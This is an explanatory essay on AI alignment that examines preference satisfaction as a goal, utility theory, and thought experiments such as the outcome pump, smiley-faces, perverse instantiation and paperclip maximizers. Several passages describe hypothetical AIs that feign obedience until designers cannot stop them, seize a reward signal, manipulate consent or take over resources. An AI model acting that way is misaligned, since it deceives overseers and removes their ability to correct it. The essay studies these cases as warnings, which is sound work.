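# Preference satisfaction and value specification: what absurd hypotheticals show about goals for AI

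## Preferences, utility functions and what it means to satisfy them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. Writers in the field have long used imagined cases to test goals that sound sensible. They suppose that a very capable machine pursues such a goal without limit, and ask whether anybody would want the result. In one case, a machine grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. In another, an AI whose only aim is to maximize the number of paperclips (the paperclip maximizer, or "Clippy") turns everything within reach into paperclips.

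Much of the debate concerns one candidate goal, satisfying human preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the thinking behind this goal the preferentist approach and describe it as the field's dominant practice. They say preferentists believe that preferences adequately represent human values, understand rationality as maximizing preference satisfaction, and want AI systems to follow the preferences of one or more humans. They dispute all three views. Other writers defend preferences as the goal, and others doubt that anyone could write down a goal that captures what humans value. These writers mostly share a vocabulary from decision theory and moral philosophy, and some of their disagreement is about how much its terms imply.

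### From rankings to numbers

A preference is an agent's ranking of one possible outcome above another. It always compares two things, whereas "good" can apply to one thing alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Some economists identify preference with choice, so that whatever a person picks is by definition what the person prefers. Most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The two definitions can give different answers when a person has no settled ranking. Somebody who must choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda will choose one, and so prefers it by the first definition, but may not have judged it better.

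A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better-ranked outcomes. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with the same stamp and thirty cents less. He can repeat this as often as he likes. The argument assumes that she finds each swap worth some payment, however many she has already made.

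Utilities that only rank outcomes are not much use for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If we relabel the 5 as 10, the outcomes stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

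We can measure the strength of someone's preferences by asking her about gambles. Suppose she ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third as holiday destinations. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she has no preference between the two offers. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale.

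The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 when this procedure works. Besides completeness and transitivity, the agent's ranking of lotteries must meet two conditions:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent faces the same added chance of some third outcome in both cases.

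An agent who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. That is, there is a function *u* such that the agent always favours the lottery with the highest value of

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$. The converse holds too. The words "as if" matter, since the theorem does not require the agent to do any such sum. Nor does it restrict what the agent cares about: a being that wants only paperclips can satisfy the conditions perfectly.

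People's choices often don't fit any utility function. In a case that goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with the remaining tickets paying nothing, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires that $0.34\,u(2400)$ exceed $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$ and the second requires the opposite. Decision theorists disagree about whether such people are making a mistake. Either way, anyone who wants to give a machine an actual person's utility function has to decide which of that person's answers to overrule.

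### Comparing one person with another

Even a perfectly consistent person does not have a unique utility function. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. Multiplying these utilities by four and adding one gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant gives another utility function for the same preferences.

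This causes trouble once there are two people. If Ann and Ben both have the holiday preferences just described, and one can go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok, adding up their utilities seems like a way to decide who goes where.

| | Ann on the 0–1 scale, Ben on the 1–5 scale | Ann on the 1–5 scale, Ben on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ann to Cardiff, Ben to Bangkok | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 + 0.75 = 5.75 |
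| Ann to Bangkok, Ben to Cardiff | 0.75 + 5 = 5.75 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The answer changes with the choice of scale, even though nothing about Ann or Ben has changed. Ann may love Cardiff while Ben merely finds it the least bad option, and we couldn't tell this from their preferences alone.

Adding up people's utilities requires a further assumption that puts them on a common scale. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a utilitarian needs common units but not a common zero point, because with a fixed population, shifting one person's zero changes every total by the same amount. A theory that judges societies by their worst-off member needs to compare utility levels. Harsanyi proposes assuming that the same psychological laws operate in everybody, so that a single function gives any person's utility from their circumstances and personal characteristics (genes, education,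 life experience).

Nobody knows what that function looks like, and Harsanyi expects people to misjudge it, most of all across cultures. He denies that this makes comparisons meaningless. People with a spare concert ticket do ask which friend would enjoy it most, and their answer can be wrong without being meaningless. He concedes that he might have no way to tell whether devotees of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. The assumption is therefore reasonable for ordinary pleasures and calamities, but less so for more unusual experiences. Preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences, added together, needs some such assumption to reach any verdict, including the odd ones its critics cite.

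### Preference, welfare and value

Talk of "what people want" tends to run together what someone prefers, what is good for that person, and what is valuable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the first gap with two tables that would look alike on a whiteboard. Each has a slot for every individual and a number for every possible world. In the preference table, the number records how much an idealized version of the individual would want that world. In the welfare table, it records how good the world is for the individual. Bob, for example, wants his sister not to suffer, even if he will never hear about it either way. His entries might look like this:

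| | Sister is well, Bob never hears | Sister suffers, Bob never hears |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preference | 10 | 0 |
| Bob's welfare | 6 | 6 |

The two rows would always agree only if Bob were entirely selfish. The first describes what Bob would in fact want, while the second depends on a view about what makes a life go well. The first table is easy to fill in for Clippy, since it ranks worlds by how many paperclips they contain, but it is far from obvious what to enter for it in the second.

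Bob's case also shows what "satisfy" means. An agent's preferences are satisfied to the degree that the world is as the agent prefers it to be, whether or not the agent knows or enjoys it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) explicitly uses this sense and distinguishes it from the mere belief that one's desire has come true. A machine tasked with producing that belief could do so by forging a letter from the sister.

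Value is a broader concept than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver remains an open question.

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three types, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. According to preference-based theories (or desire theories), getting what one wants makes a life go well. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. This division is contested, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one.

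Each type has a familiar difficulty. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a barely sentient oyster that lives long enough has a better life than a flourishing human who dies at eighty, and many people reject that conclusion however long the oyster lives. Objective-list theories can be accused of paternalism, because someone has to decide what goes on the list. Preference-based theories have trouble with malicious wishes and with wishes like Bob's that do not concern the wisher's own life. Their defenders usually reply by counting only some preferences, but someone then has to choose which ones, so the same charge of paternalism applies.

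Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not by itself show that the numbers their method produces measure welfare, because its conditions mention only preferences. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that nobody has shown those numbers to measure well-being, as opposed to a person's ranking of gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against this objection.

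### Which preferences?

People also want things because of mistaken beliefs. A diner orders the mussels without knowing that they have gone off. Her actual preference is for the mussels, but her informed preference, the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts, is for something else. Knowing the facts does not always correct a preference, though. A man in a rage may know everything relevant about his job and still want to resign, then change his mind in the morning.

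Idealized preferences are what an agent would prefer with more knowledge, clearer thinking and more time to reflect. Richard Arneson's version requires thorough deliberation, full pertinent information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. In Peter Railton's version, what counts is what the idealized person would want the actual person to desire. For example, a tourist who knew everything would not need a map, but would want her ordinary self to carry one. Zhuang sets out Railton's account in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* before criticizing it.

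Idealization deals with the spoiled mussels, but it makes preferences much harder to observe. We can't easily infer a person's idealized preferences from their present preferences and circumstances, and there may not even be a single idealized set. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, worries that idealization is indeterminate and circular, because different ways of idealizing a person may lead to different values, and choosing between them seems to require values the person already has.

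### Stating a goal for a machine

Value specification, which some writers call value identification, is the task of defining a goal whose pursuit would produce outcomes people value. The definition can be indirect. For example, it can refer to someone's idealized preferences without listing them.

Specifying a goal and getting a machine to adopt it are separate tasks, and either can fail without the other. Suppose a developer wants a robot to keep a house clean. If she defines "clean" as "the camera sees no dust" and the robot covers its camera, it has adopted the goal she specified, but she specified it badly. Now suppose her definition is flawless and she rewards the robot for meeting it, but trains it only in houses with white floors. The robot may learn to make floors white, and paint any dark ones it finds. In that case the specification was fine, but the robot learned a different goal.

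Most of the older thought experiments assume the second problem is solved. Muehlhauser and Helm, for instance, set aside machines that maximize a reward signal, because these might seize control of the signal. They assume instead a future system that runs on a utility function over states of the world and pursues whatever goal its programmers put in. This assumption isolates the question of which goal to put in, but it is a large one, because developers shape the behaviour of today's AI systems through training and cannot write a utility function into them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned of both problems in a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote. He wrote that human goals are themselves ambiguous, so better communication would not be enough, and that a slight accident of design could lead a self-improving program to put its own goals first.

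The worry about specification is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company will pay £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

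Both men have ordinary preferences in the sense used above. The father prefers having £200 to not having it, *other things equal*. But a preference ranks whole outcomes, while a wish specifies only one feature of them, so a power can deliver that feature along with any other consequences. The outcome pump, a later thought experiment, replaces the talisman with an imaginary device that can do the same.

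Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the story of the monkey's paw to real machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a factory that is run for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles it cannot sell. It also imagines a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. Wiener therefore warns, in his best-known remark, that we should make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

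Wiener limited that remark to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started, because the action is too fast and too hard to undo. Checkers programs of his day already learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and he expected that people would often understand what such machines were doing only long after they had finished. The bottle manufacturer goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If he had seen the warehouse filling up in time, he would have lost only a few pallets of bottles, even with the same badly chosen goal.

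## The case that human values are too complex to write down as a goal

Wiener's bottle manufacturer could have saved himself by looking into the warehouse in time. Later writers invented cases in which nobody gets that chance, so the outcome depends entirely on the original goal. From these cases they drew a thesis called the complexity of value, which holds that what humans value has no short description, so any goal short enough to write down will leave out something people care about. The cases range from crude goals, such as moving a woman away from a fire, to goals that include almost everything people value and still lead to a future few people would choose.

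### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes without understanding them. This "outcome pump" contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen event occurs. If its owner sets it to reset time unless a coin lands heads, she will see heads when she tosses the coin. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and it fails mechanically if she asks for something too improbable. It has no mind, so it can't twist her words out of malice as genies in stories do.

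The owner can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If an outcome $o$ would normally have probability $P(o)$, and the pump resets time with probability $r(o)$ when it occurs, then its probability with the pump running is proportional to

$$P(o)\,\bigl(1 - r(o)\bigr).$$

A fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails will land tails 99 times in 100. Graded settings let the owner ask for as much of something as possible. If she had a mysterious machine that spits out money, she might choose a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. This multiplies the odds of getting $100 rather than $10 by ten, and she can keep lowering the reset probability for larger sums. She will tend to get a large payout without knowing the largest one available.

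Now the owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner can't go in because she uses a wheelchair. The pump does not accept English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. She holds up a photo of her mother's head and shoulders, has the pump select the body attached to them, and sets the reset probability to fall as her mother gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her mother's shattered body high into the air, quickly increasing its distance from the centre.

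The pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the owner presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, which ought to rule out whatever would upset her enough to press it. As she reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes her. That future also scores well, because the setting penalizes only pressing the button, not the regret it stands for, and she dies before she can press it.

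If she had forbidden explosions, for instance by excluding futures in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, her mother would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish in mock-legal language that also excludes the walls crumbling, so that the building no longer has an inside, and a rescue worker carrying out the body after the fire has burned down. Each condition rules out an outcome that somebody has foreseen, and people are bad at foreseeing outcomes they would never choose. "Get my mother out" sounds safe because no rescuer would think of blowing up the building.

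Yudkowsky's evidence for this blind spot comes from biology. Some early biologists thought that natural selection in favour of small groups would produce animals that hold back from breeding. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is obvious in hindsight, since a cannibal leaves more offspring than an animal that gives up breeding. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

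Adding "alive" to the wish would help, but the owner cares about much more than that. She would prefer her mother unburned, and would rather a firefighter led her out than a monster seized her, though she would choose the monster over the fire. She would accept the death of the family dog to save her mother, but would prefer to avoid it. Would she accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue? Would her answers change if her mother had a terminal illness and eighteen months to live? She could probably answer most of these questions if asked, but she could not have listed them beforehand. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". His claim is about how much a goal must contain, and in a 2024 note he denies that it was ever about what a machine could understand.

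### The smiling-faces dispute

If values are too complex to write down, a developer might try to teach them by example. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour. In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a system trained this way might put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same category as smiling human faces. If it did, a superintelligence built on it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

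Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. He added that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition in a 2004 paper. Two days later, he complained that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not shown a general problem. In his published response, *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that even simple feed-forward networks can learn to tell smiley-faces from human faces.

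In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to describe the general problem. He begins with a story that may never have happened. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of empty forest. The network then classifies another 100 photos perfectly, but it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

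The story depends on how many possible concepts there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A concept sorts all of these into positive and negative cases, so there are $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of them. If the examples include smiles, frowns, cats and a boat, both "human smile" and "human smile or molecular smiley-face" fit. Which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency towards some concepts over others.

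Yudkowsky thinks people find the right answer obvious because they know what they want to use the concept for. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but would exclude painted smiles when choosing a goal for a superintelligence. In new situations, even people don't know whether a concept applies. Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, went on breathing for years while courts argued over her life support. Pictures from ancient Greece of living and dead people would not settle whether withdrawing that support was murder, since nobody there had to face the question.

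Hibbard was right on the narrow point, since a developer who thinks of smiley-faces can label some as negative examples, and image classifiers now make far finer distinctions. But this deals with only one foreseen case, like the ban on explosions. The counting argument is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to every learner, including a child who learns the word "smile" from a few faces, and children generalize well enough. Whether a machine will do the same depends on how closely its inductive bias matches ours, which we can't learn by counting concepts.

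Yudkowsky has a better argument, which assumes that the AI's concept of a smile covers exactly the faces Hibbard would call smiling. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful, it can remove someone's face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. The AI still classifies smiles correctly, but its goal is wrong because Hibbard wanted the happiness that normally produces them. Hibbard's 2004 version let people's expressions of agreement reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky expects that machine to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

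### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", which means achieving a stated goal in a way that defeats the intention behind it. In his first example, a machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant grins. If its designers rule out interference with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. This is wireheading, the production of pleasure without the events that normally cause it. A more efficient machine would copy people's minds onto computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of bliss and play it in a loop.

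Many readers object that such an intelligent machine would know what its designers meant. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom agrees, but the machine's goal is to make people smile, not to do what its designers meant. Similarly, a tax adviser can know that the legislature never intended a loophole and use it anyway, because her job is to reduce her client's bill. Bostrom adds that the machine might take an interest in what its designers meant in order to appear obedient until they could no longer stop it. His answer assumes that the designers fixed the machine's goal before it understood them and that the goal never changes afterwards.

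Modest goals are not safe either. Suppose a machine's only goal is that ten paperclips exist. After making ten, it is 99.9% sure of the count, so stopping gives it an expected utility of 0.999. Building better instruments and counting again might raise that to 0.9999. The gain is tiny, but the machine's utility function contains nothing else that could outweigh it, so the machine keeps building instruments as long as it can reduce its doubt. People leave "and then stop bothering" out of their requests because a human assistant wouldn't need to be told.

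A member of the reading group suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". He argued that a machine that can understand "ten paperclips" can presumably understand the rest. But nearly all the content of the request is in that added condition. Every action disturbs the world somehow, so the machine needs to know which disturbances people mind before it can avoid them.

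The paperclip maximizer, which has no upper limit on how many paperclips it makes, is older than the book. In its best-known early version, from Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips suit the example because nobody values them for their own sake, so no reader suspects that the machine has discovered something worthwhile.

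The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, thinks that dystopias of this kind project the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. He says that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom accepts this distinction. The machine he imagines has no urge to dominate anybody, and it takes resources only to make more paperclips or to become more certain that it has made ten.

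### Futures that lack one thing

Nobody would seriously propose paperclips as humanity's goal, so one could reply to these cases that we should describe human values carefully and accept a few mistakes. Yudkowsky answers this in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by removing a single item from nearly complete sets of human values. In his main example, a mind has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever.

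Yudkowsky describes two more such minds. One has human feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure this second mind is possible. He takes such cases to show value fragility, the claim that strong optimization for slightly wrong values produces a future that is worth little by the right ones. Since he picked the cases for that purpose, they show at most that leaving out some values would have this effect.

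*In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky wrote in the same month, argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored the way humans do. Curiosity seems useful for almost any goal, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options, but exploration helps only up to a point. Suppose that the best experience found so far is worth 100 points a day and that a million days remain. Another day of searching means giving up 100 points. If that day has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding an experience worth 101 points a day, the average gain is a thousandth of a point. An efficient agent would stop searching and repeat the best thing it knows, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake, long after it has stopped being useful.

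Human boredom is also hard to define. People don't want to be bored by breathing or by physics working the same way every day, but they do get bored with one level of *Super Mario Brothers*, even if the colours change slightly. Yudkowsky suggests that we need a middle range of novelty, in activities that can still teach us something. One commenter asked whether this was human boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people happily succeed in the same way year after year. Another contrasted players who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with players who must have the newest *Final Fantasy*. If people disagree this much about one value, a developer who remembered to include it would still struggle to write it down.

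In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", also from January 2009, an AI's creator gives it the goal of making people happy and adds 107 precautions. It must not lie to people, arrange their lives for them or tamper with their minds. The AI improves itself in about three hours, and a man named Stephen Grass wakes up in a cell on Mars. His body will no longer age, guards in the air prevent lethal violence, and he can live on cake. The AI has concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it is forbidden to do. It has therefore sent the sexes to separate places and created an ideal companion for everyone, and Stephen will not see his wife and daughter again for decades.

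The AI tells Stephen that it can predict all his arguments and knows exactly how people would have wanted its goal to be written. But its creator did not design it to stop when a person objects, because people can be wrong about what will make them happy. One precaution does work. The AI must cease to exist once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. This happens while Stephen is talking to it, but its changes to the world remain.

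The story is more than another tale of a bad wish because the AI keeps every rule. The ban on altering minds even leads to the separation, because it rules out the gentler-looking way to reach the same goal. Yet many readers defended the outcome. They pointed out that nobody grows old any more and that couples could reunite after some decades if they still wanted to. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. These readers were mostly comparing Stephen's world with the present one, and it can be better than the present and still far worse than what the same AI could have produced. But their response is a problem for arguments of this kind, which depend on readers agreeing that something has gone wrong.

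The AI in "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a fan fiction story by Iceman, has a better goal than happiness. According to the story's TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and the head of the games studio builds an AI to run it in the character of a pony princess. The AI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and it is not allowed to force anyone to do anything. It learns to copy human minds into the game, a process that destroys the body, and it persuades almost everybody to move in.

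The AI reads people's values accurately and gives most of them lives they enjoy, so the problems come from the rest of its instructions. It needs a person's consent before copying their mind, but the consent need not be informed, and it gets one reluctant man drunk before asking him. It must satisfy the values of humans, and its definition of a human covers one alien species it meets, but it takes apart other species and their planets for material to build more computers. It also requires everyone to be a pony. TV Tropes notes that some readers took the story for wish-fulfilment until somebody explained that it was cosmic horror. The inhabitants of the game could easily make the same mistake, since they will probably never find out about the aliens.

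Stories can't show that any of this is likely. An author decides what the AI can do and what its creator forgets, so a story shows at most that a certain goal is compatible with a certain outcome. It doesn't show how likely developers are to choose that goal, or how likely a machine is to gain enough power to pursue it without anybody correcting it along the way. A story does provide evidence about its readers. Someone who follows the AI's reasoning, finds no mistake in it and still recoils probably values something that the goal left out. She may not know what it is, because Stephen loses his wife, his daughter, his home and his say in the matter all at once, and different readers may object to different losses.

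### From the cases to the thesis

Yudkowsky states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Since a human brain is finite, some finite program would reproduce all the judgements a person would make about possible outcomes. Yudkowsky claims that the shortest such program is long. If he is right, any much shorter goal must differ from the person's judgements about some outcomes, and a powerful optimizer may well bring about one of those outcomes.

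The cases support this only indirectly. They show that a list of conditions keeps growing, but a short rule can generate a long list. Yudkowsky himself compares the owner of the pump to a programmer who teaches a machine arithmetic one fact at a time, first that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, then that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, and so on forever. Yet the rule for addition takes only a few lines. A hedonist could likewise say that every condition in the burning building case follows from the rule that outcomes are better the more pleasure and the less pain they contain.

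The thesis needs a reason to think that values have no such rule. One reason is that the obvious candidates fail. A goal of maximising happiness, for example, leads to Bostrom's loop of recorded bliss, which most people don't want. Another reason comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it did so by giving them many separate drives, which people now pursue for their own sake. People enjoy sex while using contraception, as *In Praise of Boredom* points out, and they seek novelty they will never use. Evolution added these drives whenever they happened to help, so one short formula is unlikely to sum them up.

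Neither reason will persuade a committed hedonist. She can agree that people's judgements are a jumble left over from evolution, but argue that those judgements are mistaken and the bliss loop is the best outcome. The cases have little force against her. They support a claim about the judgements people actually make, which is enough for a developer who wants to build something that people would endorse.

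Even if the thesis is true, it rules out only goals that spell out what people value. A goal could still refer to people without listing what they value. Yudkowsky allows that one very short wish, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", is safe to say to a genie who shares all of the speaker's standards. One commenter proposed a similar wish, that the genie interpret his wishes as he would. Another replied that large parts of his interpretation might not exist until somebody asked him about a particular case.

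### If the pump favoured ordinary routes

Some readers of the 2007 essay think it exaggerates the danger of the pump. Firefighters bring people out of burning buildings far more often than gas explosions do, and the pump starts from the probabilities that events already have. Suppose that, without the pump, there is a 10% chance that firefighters carry the mother 50 metres from the centre of the building and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays inside.

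The owner could use a simple cut-off. Time never resets if her mother is more than 30 metres away after twenty minutes, and otherwise it resets with probability 99.9%. Alternatively, she could ask for as much distance as possible, so that the chance of escaping a reset grows tenfold with every five metres. The formula for the pump then gives these probabilities:

| | Without the pump | With the cut-off | With distance maximized |
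|---|---|---|---|
| Mother stays inside | 90% | 0.9% | almost 0 |
| Firefighters carry her out | 10% | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| Explosion throws her out | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 99.999% |

Neither setting requires the mother to be alive, but the cut-off very probably saves her. The risk therefore depends on how extreme the owner's request is as well as on what she leaves out, and the essay's conclusion that no wish is safe with this device is too strong. A moderate request for something already fairly likely could be quite safe.

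This is an exception to the thesis but doesn't refute it. The cut-off works because firefighters want the people they rescue to survive, which supplies the values that the setting omits. If no fire crew is coming, the most likely way out of the building may be a fatal jump. There is no ordinary way to grant a wish to end ageing. The readers also disagreed about which probabilities the pump would use. If it worked by shifting tiny physical events over a few seconds, a spark beside a gas pipe might be easier to bring about than a fire crew's early arrival, however rare such explosions are. "Ordinary" has to mean ordinary for people, and somebody would have to build that meaning into the machine.

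### Solutions nobody thought of

Confining a machine to familiar routes also makes it less useful. Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, observes that one of the main reasons to use AI is to find solutions its designers have not thought of. The designers cannot have intended a solution that never occurred to them. If a perverse instantiation is a way of reaching a goal that violates their intentions, it isn't clear why a brilliant new solution does not count as one. He concludes that the concept is quite vague, mainly because "intention" is ambiguous.

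The burning building shows why that word matters. The pump's owner may plan for a firefighter to carry her mother down the stairs. Her aim is for her mother to get out, and her reason is that she wants her mother to go on living in good health. If a passing helicopter lifted her mother off the roof instead, the owner would be delighted, even though that wasn't the plan. The explosion also departs from the plan, but it gets her mother out in a way that defeats the reason for wanting her out.

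Bostrom's concept survives on this reading, in which a solution is perverse if it defeats the designers' reasons for wanting the goal, whether or not it is surprising. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. Nobody would call the move perverse, because it served everything the designers wanted from a Go program. This was easy to judge because winning is nearly all that anyone wants from a Go move. A city that asks a machine to reduce traffic cares about many other things too. It would welcome a new way of timing the lights but reject a plan that forces half the residents to move away. To tell the machine in advance which surprises are welcome, the city would have to describe what its residents want from living there.

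## The case for making human preferences the goal

The city might be able to tell the machine to satisfy residents' preferences, whatever they are, without describing them, just as a will can leave money to "my grandchildren" before any of them are born. The machine would then have to find out what the residents prefer, and its designers would not need to foresee every condition. The moral argument for this proposal is older than the worry about AI. The proposal also has a mathematical version, in which the machine starts out uncertain about exactly what its goal is.

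### Who decides what is good for a person

The economist John Harsanyi made the moral argument in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. His principle of preference autonomy holds that when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Rival theories use somebody else's criterion. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, but someone working on a problem usually wants to solve it, not just to feel good. The philosopher G. E. Moore counted mental states of intrinsic worth, such as the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replies that people plainly want other things too, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't.

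Harsanyi doesn't think we should grant every wish. He distinguishes the manifest preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her true preferences. These are his version of idealized preferences, the ones she would have if she were fully informed, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. In his view, telling a friend that what he wants is bad for him can only mean that it conflicts with something the friend wants at a deeper level.

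Carlsmith adds that a helper who uses any theory of welfare other than preference satisfaction often ends up "imposing your will" on people. Suppose an altruist can either send Bob on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day builds a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the utopia. If she sends him on the cruise because it would be better *for him*, she has promoted his welfare but ignored his request.

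In another of his cases, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give each of them five units of pleasure, or give Sally nine and Bob none. A hedonist helper would choose the equal split because it produces ten units in total instead of nine. But Sally and Bob both want Sally to have the nine, and would still want this after any amount of reflection, so only the helper prefers the equal split.

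A hedonist who believes in objective facts about welfare can answer this charge by saying that she is giving Sally and Bob what is really good for them, and that they are mistaken about what that is. The charge is more serious for someone who thinks there are no such facts, because her theory of welfare is then just another preference, one that Sally and Bob don't share.

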